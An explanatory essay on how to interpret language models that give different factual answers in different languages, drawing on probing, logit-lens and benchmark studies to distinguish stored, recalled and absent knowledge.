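# Stored knowledge and belief in language models that answer differently across languages

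## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, learns from text and answers questions in many languages. Sometimes its answer to a plain factual question changes when only the language of the question changes. Such an answer is a *language-divergent answer*, and it raises a question for both computer science and the philosophy of mind about what the model believes on the matter, if it believes anything.

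A language model may correctly answer Ottawa when asked in English for the capital of Canada, but answer Toronto when asked in another language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in Llama 2, a model that Meta released in 2023, which gave the Chinese name for Toronto when asked in Chinese. From here on, the example uses Swahili instead of Chinese because Swahili is a *low-resource language*, one with little text available for training. *VLURes* (2025), a benchmark for such languages, includes it. The Swahili version is only an illustration, since the 17 languages in Wang and colleagues' question set do not include Swahili.

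In models newer than Llama 2, inconsistency across languages mostly affects rarer facts. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, tested two models from 2025 on 783 hard questions, asking each question in 12 to 42 languages. GLM-4.5-Air answered 482 of them correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. It failed 292 in every language and got nine right in every language. Qwen3-30B was inconsistent in the same way on 419. Many of these questions are obscure, so we can infer little from these shares about everyday questions.

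### Four readings of the same two answers

On the *uneven-access view*, the model has one belief, that Ottawa is Canada's capital, and can reach it from English but not from Swahili. The model may fail to retrieve the fact when asked in Swahili, or it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Swahili. Only this view predicts that a repair containing nothing about Canada will work. Suppose engineers adjust the model using only other countries, so that it gets better at turning the facts it has into Swahili answers. If its Swahili answer about Canada then changes to Ottawa and stays there, the fact must already have been in the model.

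On the *separate-beliefs view*, the model has a different belief for each language or group of languages. For example, it might believe in English that the capital of Canada is Ottawa and in Swahili that it is Toronto. If so, its answers to a range of related questions should consistently fit Toronto in Swahili and Ottawa in English. In Swahili, it should say that the capital is also Canada's largest city, which is true of Toronto but not Ottawa, and that the parliament is in Toronto. Saying that the capital is the largest city is weak evidence by itself, since the model might just associate capitals with big cities. If the model instead believed the capital was Ottawa but had trouble reaching that belief in Swahili, there would be no reason to expect its Swahili answers to fit Toronto consistently.

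Training can leave knowledge learned in one language largely unavailable in another. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on text in pairs of languages that included invented facts, and found that seeing a fact in one language barely improved recall in the other. They did not add conflicting answers, so the models lacked the fact in one language rather than holding a contrary belief.

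According to the *no-stable-belief view*, the model's answers fit neither the pattern of believing Ottawa nor that of believing Toronto. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel the behavioural standard that a model that believes something should state it, or something to the same effect, consistently when asked directly. Models pick their words with some randomness, so their answers can vary even when the question is the same. The view predicts that repeating and rewording the question in English will change the answer about as much as switching to Swahili does, even though Ottawa will still come up far more often than it would by guessing.

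Repeated sampling is the natural way to check. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports ten answers per fact from four models at each of two randomness settings, with varied wording, and calls the models' factual behaviour across languages "systematically unstable". Instability between languages would also occur under the uneven-access and separate-beliefs views, so the more informative comparison is with the variation within each language. Bandarkar and colleagues found significantly more variation from run to run in lower-resource languages, so a single answer of "Toronto" in Swahili may be noise.

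On the *nothing-known reading*, the model never stored the fact, and its English answer of Ottawa was a guess or an artefact of the test. A guess on a four-option question is right one time in four, and asking in many languages makes at least one lucky answer more likely. If a model with no knowledge had a one-in-twenty chance of being right in each language, independently, it would be right in at least one of 31 languages about 80 percent of the time. This reading therefore predicts that if the options are removed and the question is reworded, the model will answer Ottawa no more often than a model that never met the fact. Gaber and colleagues tested models on invented facts, which the models could not have learned elsewhere, and without the planted text they scored around chance. The nothing-known reading is hard to take seriously for the capital of Canada, but it is a real concern for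 the obscure questions that two models answer inconsistently across 31 languages.

### From the question to the answer

Some of these predictions concern what goes on inside the model, and checking them takes a little vocabulary.

A model reads text as *tokens*, pieces that may be a word or part of one, and produces its answer one token at a time. "Colosseum" takes four tokens in one version of Llama 3.1, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool that lets non-experts look inside models. In the Canada case, the model only has to produce the token or tokens that follow "The answer is:". A test that checks only the first token can accept a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues found one model answering "South America" in Chinese where the right answer was "Antarctica", and the two Chinese names begin with the same token.

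The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of stages called *layers*. At each layer, a token's list can be updated with information from the tokens before it. A token's list at a given layer is called a *hidden state*. In the question about Canada, the hidden state at the final colon can include information from "capital" and "Canada". After the last layer, the model converts that hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and "Ottawa" or "Toronto" gets the highest score.

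*Parametric knowledge* is what a model can state from its weights, the numbers fixed by training, without documents or search. If a chatbot looks up Canada's capital and copies the name from a page, its answer is no evidence about its weights. Within parametric knowledge, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate *encoding*, having the fact in the weights, from *recall*, producing it on request. A model could encode that Ottawa is Canada's capital but fail to recall it when asked in Swahili.

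The *logit lens* treats a middle layer of a model as if it were the last. Apart from a normalising step, a model's real output is softmax(*W h*ₗₐₛₜ), where *h*ₗₐₛₜ is the hidden state at the last layer, *W* is the table of numbers that turns hidden states into token scores, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The lens replaces *h*ₗₐₛₜ with the hidden state from an earlier layer. When Llama 2 is given the Chinese question about Canada, the lens shows "Ottawa", in English, in the middle layers and the Chinese for "Toronto" at the end.

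The lens is a rough instrument. The top-ranked word at one layer may be gone a few layers later. Lincroft and colleagues also note that the model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network. Through the lens, Llama 2's middle layers lean towards English, so an English "Ottawa" there needs to be interpreted with some care.

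A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained to read one property from hidden states. To train one to detect truth, researchers collect the hidden states for many statements labeled true or false, such as "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" (true) and "Toronto is the capital of Canada" (false). The probe learns a weight for each number in the hidden state, adds up the weighted numbers, and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes of this kind, trained on 80 percent of the statements and tested on the rest, were most accurate in the middle layers.

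When a model's answers differ across languages, an interesting test is to train a probe in one language and test it in another. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) trains probes on Hindi or on English and tests them on text that mixes the two. In the Canadian example, a probe would be trained on English statements and then tested on whether it marks the Swahili sentence about Ottawa as true. Even if it did, the probe may have learned to do the task itself, a concern that *Not One Belief* (2026) raises about probes in general. Its score would then be weak evidence of what the model had encoded.

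The lens and the probe only observe the model. A *causal intervention* changes a hidden state or a weight to see whether the answer changes. The most common kind, activation patching, takes three runs. The model processes the English question, then the Swahili question, and then the Swahili question again with one hidden state replaced by its counterpart from the English run. If the answer changes from Toronto to Ottawa, that hidden state carried enough information to change it. If the answer stays the same, the information was somewhere else, so researchers repeat the swap across many layers and tokens.

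Researchers can also intervene by switching off parts of a model. Bandarkar and colleagues worked with models that divide most of their weights into thousands of small blocks and use only a few blocks for each token. For each question, they switched off the blocks that were more active in languages where the model answered correctly. Switching off about 20 of 6,000 blocks made a previously correct answer wrong in over 40 percent of cases.

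### Propositions and credences

On the usual view, the English sentence "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and the Swahili sentence "Mji mkuu wa Kanada ni Ottawa" express one *proposition*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* entry stipulates that propositions are the things that people can share as objects of belief and that are true or false in the primary sense. The puzzle about Canada depends on this idea, because the two answers conflict only if both are about the same thing. Some philosophers don't accept that translations share a single object. They compare translations to two red things, which are both red without our having to add a third thing, redness, to which both are related. This dispute matters little for the capital of Canada, because the English sentence and its translation are true in the same circumstances, which is enough for a conflict.

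Full belief, one of two forms of belief, is all or nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lists three such attitudes towards a proposition: believing it, believing its negation, and suspending judgement. It doesn't name a fourth for believing both, since most theorists agree that nobody ought to do so. On the separate-beliefs view, the model comes very close to believing both a proposition and its negation.

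A *credence*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word, is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident that Ottawa is the capital of Canada has a credence of 0.8 in that proposition. On the standard theory, credences in mutually exclusive propositions cannot add up to more than 1. Suppose a model asked for the capital answers Ottawa 90 percent of the time in English and Toronto 70 percent of the time in Swahili. Treating these frequencies as credences gives 0.9 for Ottawa and 0.7 for Toronto, which add up to 1.6 even though Canada has only one capital. So either the model has two sets of credences, or the frequency of an answer in at least one language is a poor measure of credence.

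### What hangs on the choice

Engineers who want to fix the Swahili answer need to know which explanation is right. If the model has the fact but cannot retrieve it when asked in Swahili, training it on more text about Canada is wasted effort. Calderon and colleagues make the same distinction for failures within one language. They say that missing facts call for more training data or a bigger model, while facts that a model encodes but cannot recall call for later training that improves its use of what it has. If the model has a separate belief in each language, engineers also have to correct the Swahili belief, because a correction in English may not change it. If the model has no stable belief, a fix for one Swahili question may fail when the question is reworded.

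The errors can also differ in kind. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model whose main failure was incoherent output, such as random numbers and mixtures of languages. When asked in a language written in the same script as English, however, it often gave the right answer in English. Correcting that second error would only require the model to reply in the right language, without learning a new fact.

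Whether "the model knows the capital of Canada" is true also depends on how the sentence is read and how strict the test is. Calderon and colleagues count a fact as known only if the model passes each of four questions about it, two in the direction of the source text and two reversed. The model passes a question if most of its gradable answers are correct. The idea is that knowledge should survive superficial changes. If a change of language is superficial, the model that answers "Toronto" in Swahili does not know the capital of Canada, however well it does in English.

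*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that it is too simple to say that a model which can name the capital of France knows it and therefore believes it. Imagining something also represents the world as being a certain way, but a false belief is a mistake, while an imagined scene isn't mistaken just because it is false. So a hidden state that represents Ottawa as Canada's capital might still fall short of a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) offers four conditions for a representation to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

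A speaker is dishonest only if what they assert differs from what they believe. On the uneven-access view there may be such a gap, because the model has stored Ottawa but answers Toronto in Swahili, though an error in moving to Swahili seems closer to a slip of the tongue than a lie. On the separate-beliefs view, the Swahili answer is sincere but false. A model that has no stable belief, or never stored the fact, has nothing to conceal, and the fair criticism would be that it answered instead of saying it did not know.

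## What a difference between two languages shows by itself

Suppose we know only that a model answered Ottawa in English and Toronto in Swahili. These answers fit all four readings, as well as several other explanations that have little to do with belief. The English answer may have been a lucky guess. The model may have misread the Swahili question, or a bad translation may have turned it into a different question. The model may have had the right answer and failed to write it in Swahili, or the grader may have marked a right answer wrong. Answers alone can rule most of this out, but it takes many more than two.

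### How much difference guessing makes

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions in both English and Swahili. It knows the answers to 40 of them in both languages and guesses at random on the other 60, separately in each language. Each guess has a one in four chance of being right, so the model should get about 11 questions (60 × 0.25 × 0.75) right in English and wrong in Swahili, and about 11 the other way around. It scores about 55 in each language, 40 from knowledge and 15 from luck, yet its results differ on 22 or 23 questions. Someone could easily present the 11 English successes as facts that the model has in English and lacks in Swahili, although they are all lucky guesses.

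Chance is equally likely to favor either language, so only a surplus of correct answers in one of them needs explaining. The usual check, McNemar's test, takes only the questions that a model got right in exactly one language and treats each as a coin toss. With 22 such questions, a split of 17 to 5 is significant at the conventional 5 percent level, and a split of 16 to 6 just misses it.

Blind guessing among four options also makes each group of questions answered correctly in only one language a third the size of the group answered wrongly in both (11 against 34 here). This ratio is only a rough guide, because a model produces more divergent pairs if it can eliminate two options before guessing, and fewer if it tends to guess the same option in both languages.

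### Exam questions in two languages

For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 four-option exam questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to translate each one into English. They sorted the questions by how much the answer depends on place. Answers to physics questions don't depend on place. National capitals count as widely documented regional facts, while traditional instruments and local cuisine usually count as knowledge found mainly in local sources.

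The paper calls a regional question "knowledge-dark" when its 23 models, taken together, score at or below chance on it both in the original language and in English. This applies to 13.6 percent of the questions about fixed regional facts, and the share is 34 percent for Ghana and 30 percent for Nigeria. The label suggests that the models as a group don't know the answer, but it is weaker evidence about any one model. With four options, chance means that about six of the 23 models answer correctly, and one of those six may know the answer. On about half of the dark questions for Ghana and Nigeria, the models score significantly below chance, which blind guessing would not produce. They tend to pick the same option, which is marked wrong, perhaps because they share a misconception or because the answer key is faulty.

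Outside the dark questions, the interesting groups are those a model gets right in only one language. Depending on the model, 11 to 17 percent of region-specific questions are answered correctly only in the original language, and 4 to 24 percent only in English. The table gives the percentages for six of the models. Each figure in the last column is a third of the figure in the column before it.

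| Model | Right only in the original language | Right only in English | Wrong in both | Expected in each one-language group from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6 | 3.8 | 17.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 18.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.6 | 6.6 | 20.5 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.3 | 8.0 | 24.1 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 11.0 | 11.2 | 34.5 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0 | 24.0 | 43.1 | 14.4 |

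For the four commercial models at the top, the English-only share is no larger than blind guessing would give. Their Ottawa and Toronto pattern on these questions, right in English and wrong in the other language, might therefore be only luck. Luck could also explain nearly all of Qwen's divergence in both directions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, has a surplus of about ten points in English-only answers. Some of the answers that are wrong in both languages are surely confident errors rather than guesses. This would reduce the number of English-only answers expected from luck, so a few of the commercial models' English-only answers may well reflect a real difference between languages.

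Romanou and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare each model's answers to the same questions in English and in the original language. Among commercial models, 210 of 355 combinations of model and language showed a significant difference, and 208 of those favoured the original language. Among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 855 of 1,800 combinations showed a significant difference, and 674 of those favoured English. That is far too many to be due to chance, but the test doesn't identify the cause. The English versions are machine translations that were not fully checked by people, and a translation that loses a local term lowers only the English score.

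A model may also answer differently because it has trouble with a language in general, and the benchmark includes a control for this. Among the questions that a model got right in English, Romanou and colleagues compute the share that it got wrong in the original language. They do this separately for regional questions and for questions like physics problems, then subtract the second share from the first. The largest remainder is Qwen 3 32B's, at 32.7 − 26.9 = 5.8 points, so general difficulty with the language seems to explain most of the errors. But a model could also fail at physics in Yorùbá because it learned the physics from English text and can't reach it from Yorùbá, and the subtraction removes those failures too. A small remainder is therefore no evidence against the uneven-access view.

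### Whether the models lack the facts

Models are much less likely to answer open questions correctly by luck, since few will guess a fertility rate. In *NaijaFacts*, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 100 questions, mostly about official Nigerian statistics. Native speakers wrote the questions in Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin and then translated them into English. The team also asked matching questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. On the Nigerian questions, the models averaged 20 percent in English and 11 percent in Yorùbá. On the British and American questions, they averaged 49 to 50 percent in English.

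Afolabi and colleagues tested whether the models knew the facts but couldn't express them in the Nigerian languages. They changed one word of the prompt so that the models answered in English, and left the question in the Nigerian language. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points for Pidgin and 1.9 for Yorùbá, and fell by 0.9 for Hausa and 0.2 for Igbo. They conclude that the main problem is not expressing the answer, and that a model that fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá does not know it.

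The test supports the claim about expression but not the claim about knowledge, because the model still had to read the question in Yorùbá. The claim about knowledge is plausible anyway for most of the questions, since the models also fail them in English. The cases that matter here are the roughly nine in a hundred, on average, that account for the drop from 20 percent to 11. One question asks for the age range of the women interviewed in Nigeria's 2024 health survey. All eight models answered it correctly in English, seven in Pidgin, six in Hausa, five in Igbo and four in Yorùbá. The answer, "15 to 49", is easy to write in any language. It would be odd to say that the four models that failed in Yorùbá don't know the answer, since they gave it in English.

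The team also ran the test on the Nigerian questions, where there was least to recover. Answering in English could recover at most about nine points in Yorùbá, and it recovered two, which may be noise with 800 answers per language. On the British and American questions, the models lose 22 to 24 points between English and Yorùbá, so a rerun there would have been much more informative. The loss also varies widely across models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 keep nearly all of their British and American knowledge when asked in a Nigerian language, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 keep about a third.

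### Misreading the question

A reading failure can look exactly like a false belief. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked Llama 3 70B which country Dijon is in. In English it answered France. In Hindi it misread the name as "De Janeiro", answered Brazil, and added some details about Rio. Brazil is the correct answer for Rio, so this response doesn't show where the model places Dijon. The misreading is visible only because the model added those details. If the prompt had asked for only the answer, as the *NaijaFacts* prompt does, the response would have been just "Brazil".

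One way to measure reading separately is to give the model a passage that contains the answer, so that it has little need to recall anything. da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models a passage and a question about it, changed only the language of the passage, and always had the models answer in English. Scores, which measured word overlap with a reference answer, were 0.078 lower on average when the passage was not in English, a drop of about 17 percent. Languages with less text available tended to lose more, but Swahili lost less than Portuguese, so the label "low-resource" is a poor guide to how well a model reads a particular language.

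Understanding the question seems to matter for harder tasks too. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) traces most of the gap between languages on reasoning problems to failures of understanding. It counts a wrong answer as such a failure if the model gets the problem right once an intervention has dealt with the difficulty of understanding it. The same check would work for the factual question about Canada. If the model can translate the Swahili question into correct English and still answers Toronto in Swahili, misreading is an unlikely explanation.

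Sometimes the model reads the question correctly, but the question was mistranslated. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes an English problem in which "every second glass" is cheaper. The German version said that each additional glass was cheaper, which changes the answer. The remedy was to retranslate any question that most strong models failed. This catches mistranslations that make the models fail, but it would miss one that makes a question easier.

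### Writing the answer and grading it

Output failures are often visible, as when a model answers in the wrong language, which is still common for Swahili questions. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3 models maths questions in ten languages and checked the language of the final answer. The 4-billion-parameter model answered Swahili questions in Swahili only 26 percent of the time, and the 32-billion-parameter model did so 64 percent of the time. A grader that accepted only Swahili answers would mark many correct answers wrong. Training for consistency doesn't necessarily help, since *PolyFact* found that its extra training made models more likely to answer in English when the answer was a proper name.

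The logit lens showed "Ottawa" inside Llama 2, which suggests that a late failure can also produce a wrong name such as "Toronto", even though that answer is a real city written in the right language. The finished answer alone doesn't show whether a late failure caused the error.

Graders are usually language models. Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, checked their grader by hand and found that it made slightly more mistakes outside English. They therefore repeated their analysis on questions whose answer is a year, which a simple program can mark. *NaijaFacts* used Claude Opus 5, one of the eight models it tested, as the grader and left human grading to future work.

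### Asking many times

Piratla and colleagues also have the best evidence that a single pair of answers can mislead. They model the probability of answer *i* as exp(*αzᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*αzⱼ*), where *zᵢ* is the answer's score and *α* is a scale. Changing the language can affect the answers in one of two ways. It can change the scores so that a different answer becomes the most probable. If it only lowers *α*, the most probable answer stays the same, but the model gives other answers more often.

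Suppose Ottawa has probability 0.9 in English and three other cities share the rest equally, so Ottawa is 27 times as likely as each of the others. If *α* is half as large for Swahili, that ratio falls to √27, or about 5.2, and Ottawa's probability falls to 0.63. Someone who asks once in each language will then get a right answer in English and a wrong one in Swahili about a third of the time (0.9 × 0.37), even though Ottawa is the model's top answer in both.

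Asking the same question repeatedly distinguishes the two cases. Averaging over more answers brings the languages together if only the scatter differs, but not if the model favours different answers in each language. Piratla and colleagues drew ten answers per question from each of five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The languages converged as the number of answers grew, and the team estimates that 90 to 95 percent of questions fit the pattern of extra scatter. Setting the randomness to zero does not have the same effect as averaging. At zero randomness, Gemini 2.5 Flash always gave 1986 as the founding year of the organisation Kreeda Bharti, which was founded in 1992. At the normal setting, its answers averaged 1991.7.

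This counts against the separate-beliefs view as a general account of these models, since that view predicts different favourite answers in different languages. The 95 percent figure deserves less weight than the 90 because it comes from items whose question and options are in different languages, where nobody would expect a separate set of beliefs. The method compares distributions of answers without checking that the model knows anything, so a model that guesses the same way in every language would also converge. The remaining 5 to 10 percent may be real disagreements or, as the team suspects, errors in the dataset. Answers also vary within one language when only the wording changes, which matters for the no-stable-belief view.

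### Facts tied to one language

Some differences between languages are systematic. Aggarwal and colleagues wrote about 800 questions of the form "In which country is Mumbai located?" in 13 languages, each tied to one country. All 14 models made errors less often when the question was in the language of the country that was the answer. Llama 3 70B was wrong 2.4 percent of the time in that language and 9.9 percent in the others. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B was wrong 10 percent of the time in that language and 46 percent in the others. Several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic but not when asked in English or Swahili.

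The natural explanation is that models learn Saudi facts mostly from Arabic text and don't transfer them well to other languages, but the design doesn't rule out guessing. In the tied language, the right answer is always that language's own country. A model that answers "Saudi Arabia" for any unfamiliar name in Arabic will therefore be right about every Saudi name without having stored any facts about them. Names are also easier to recognise in their own script, as the Dijon case shows.

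These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the pattern also appears in stronger ones. On the region-specific questions of Romanou and colleagues, the four commercial models of 2026 score 4 to 10 points higher in the original language than in English. Those are exam questions with varied answers, so a model gains little by naming the local country. The pattern reverses for Nigerian statistics, where Yorùbá questions about Nigeria had the lowest scores of any combination of language and country in *NaijaFacts*. I suspect a language helps only where people have written the fact down in it, and Nigeria's statistical record is mostly in English.

 

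### Thinking in another language

If a model recalls some facts more easily in one language, it might help to make it think in that language whatever the language of the question. Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested this with multiple-choice questions about Chinese, Korean and Arabic subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite scored 78.1 percent on the Korean set in Korean and 67.6 percent in English translation. Telling it to think in Korean and answer in English raised the English score to 69.3 percent, which closed about a sixth of the gap. Gains for the other sets and models were mostly similar or smaller. The model also didn't reliably follow such instructions. When told to think in Chinese and answer in English, Gemini gave only 28 percent of its responses in English.

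One of Kang and Kim's results is hard to explain by luck. They ran every question three times in each language. Of the 1,345 questions in the Korean set, Llama 3.1 70B got 27 right in every English run and wrong in every Korean run, and 51 right in every Korean run and wrong in every English run. Independent blind guesses would give about nine of each. A model that leans towards the same option each time it sees the same wording could still produce some of these results without knowing the answer.

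Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, so we can partly see which language they reason in, and often it isn't the language of the question. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that Qwen3 and GPT-OSS models default to English reasoning on a multilingual maths test. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, finds that reasoning in English works as well as or better than reasoning in the question's own language, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro is the least sensitive to the choice. However, *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) reports that models sometimes introduce errors while translating the question into English. A model that reasons in English may therefore get a Swahili question wrong because it mistranslated the question, even if it then recalled the facts correctly in English.

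Ye and colleagues report that larger models lose most of the differences between languages in maths but still recall cultural facts more accurately in the language of the culture. They trained Qwen3 models to choose a thinking language for each question, using only reasoning that the models had produced themselves. On 1,696 English questions about cultures around the world, the 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 78.2 to 81.6 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model's from 81.3 to 82.0 percent. The training used reference answers to choose which reasoning to keep, so it may have added a little outside information.

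If a model reliably goes from wrong to right when only its thinking language changes, while the question and the language of the answer stay the same, then the fact was already in its weights. That counts against the nothing-known reading for those questions, but it doesn't distinguish the uneven-access view from the separate-beliefs view. Thinking in Korean may help the model retrieve the one fact it has, or it may lead the model to use a Korean belief that differs from its English one, and either would raise the score by the same amount.

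## Facts a model stores but does not state

Models also fail to state stored facts within a single language. A model can answer an English question incorrectly but state the same fact correctly, in English, in other circumstances. Translation plays no part in such a failure, so it is a good case for working out what it means for a model to store a fact without stating it.

### Four tests of one fact

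According to Wikipedia, the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. Calderon and colleagues use this fact to illustrate their tests, and it helps distinguish four abilities that the word "know" can refer to.

Calderon and colleagues test *encoding* by giving the model the text of the Wikipedia page up to the point where Paterson's name should appear and checking whether the model fills it in. *Recall* here means naming him when asked only who the bassist was. *Recognition* means picking him from a list that also includes James Grant, Neil Cunningham and Stuart Kerr. *Use* means relying on the fact to answer another question, such as where the band's original bassist was born.

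A model may complete the page with "Bobby Paterson" but name someone else when asked the question without the page. It may pick him from the list even if it would never write his name unprompted. It may also name him when asked about the band but fail to name the band when asked about him.

A fact is *stored but inaccessible* to a question if the model fails to produce it in answer to that question, but does produce it under some other condition that doesn't give the answer away. Inaccessibility therefore depends on how the model is asked. Calderon and colleagues count a model as knowing a fact only if it passes all four questions asked without the page text, but as encoding the fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that include the text. A single success is enough to show that the fact is in the weights, but the model can't reach it reliably if it fails even one question.

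A model can fail to use a fact even after finding it. Biran and colleagues (2024; summarised in *Before the Word*, 2026) studied questions with an unstated middle step, such as the one about the bassist's birthplace, which requires his name. The models worked out the middle step in early layers but did the second step in late ones. Copying a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one gave the model more layers for the second step and corrected up to 66 percent of the wrong answers.

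Information can also be readable in a hidden state before it influences the answer. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, compared questions such as which continent Kenya is in and which continent China is in. In Qwen 2.5 3B, they isolated the part of the hidden state that marks which country the question is about and flipped it to the other country. They could read that part in early layers, but flipping it there had no detectable effect. The flip changed the answer only in later layers. The pattern varied between models, and Llama had no sustained stretch of layers where the flip worked. Reading a fact from a hidden state with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model relies on it.

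### Knowledge as ranking

Because a single answer can mislead, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. For a question *q*, they collect plausible answers, form every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, and score each answer with some method that uses the model:

*K_q* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

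*K* is the average of *K_q* over all wordings of the question. *K\** is 1 if *K* equals 1, meaning that every pair is ranked correctly, and 0 otherwise.

Both numbers depend on the scoring method. An external method uses only the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, while an internal method can also use the model's hidden states. A model has *hidden knowledge* of a set of facts if some internal method gives a higher average *K* than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

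One test question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called B58, and Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, usually answered BMW. The candidate answers included two correct ones (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones (BMW, BMW Group, BMW engines and Stellantis), which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer.

| Scoring method | Score for "Volvo Buses" | Score for "BMW" | Pairs ranked correctly |
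|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | about 0 | 0.761 | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 0.001 | 0.873 | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of replying "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.980 | 0.941 | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe on the hidden state | 0.465 | 0.024 | 8 of 8 |

When asked to judge the answers, the model rated "Volvo Buses" as highly as "BMW Group", so it recognised the right answer but could not reject a wrong one. Only the probe distinguished all the right answers from the wrong ones.

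Gekhman and colleagues ran this comparison on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They drew 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer by hand if it was not among them. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could answer. In all 12 combinations of model and subject, *K* was higher for the probe than for any external method, by 40 percent on average. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

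For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never wrote the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share was 7.2 percent under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1 percent. An answer missing from 1,000 samples probably has less than a 0.3 percent chance of appearing on any one try.

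If a model usually answers "Toronto" when asked repeatedly in Swahili for Canada's capital, the averaging method from the previous section counts that as a real difference between languages. The method can't show whether the model also has Ottawa stored but almost never writes it in Swahili.

The study used one wording per question, although the definition covers every wording. The answers added by hand could also bias the results. The model's own wrong answers may include invented names, while the correct answer is always a real person or company, so a probe could score it higher for that reason without linking it to the question. The B58 example eases this concern because BMW and Stellantis are also real companies.

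### How much the strongest models store

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and four sizes of Gemma 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They relied on behaviour alone because the models' hidden states were mostly inaccessible. They wrote ten questions for each fact, and each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. They didn't allow thinking in the encoding test, because a model that reasons might work out an answer it hadn't stored. They then assigned each fact to one of five profiles.

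| Profile | Stored | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
| Direct recall | yes | yes | not required |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had 95 to 98 percent of the facts stored, but failed to recall 26 to 34 percent directly and 11 to 12 percent even with thinking. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 to 23 percent, while recall failures became a larger share of the errors. Larger models therefore store more facts but don't necessarily get better at recalling them.

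These models fail on rare facts mostly because they don't recall what they have stored. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed and most-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages they used. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare ones and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

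Recall also depends on the direction of the question. If the Wikipedia text mentions the band before the bassist, a question that gives the bassist and asks for the band is reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its stored facts when asked in the direction of the text and 74 percent when asked in reverse. With multiple-choice options, reversed questions were no longer harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions and fail only at producing the answer.

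Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. In GPT-5 it narrowed the gap between the two directions from nine points to two. Across the models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40 to 65 percent of stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20 percent of facts that failed the encoding test. If thinking mainly produced better guesses, it should have helped more with facts that weren't stored.

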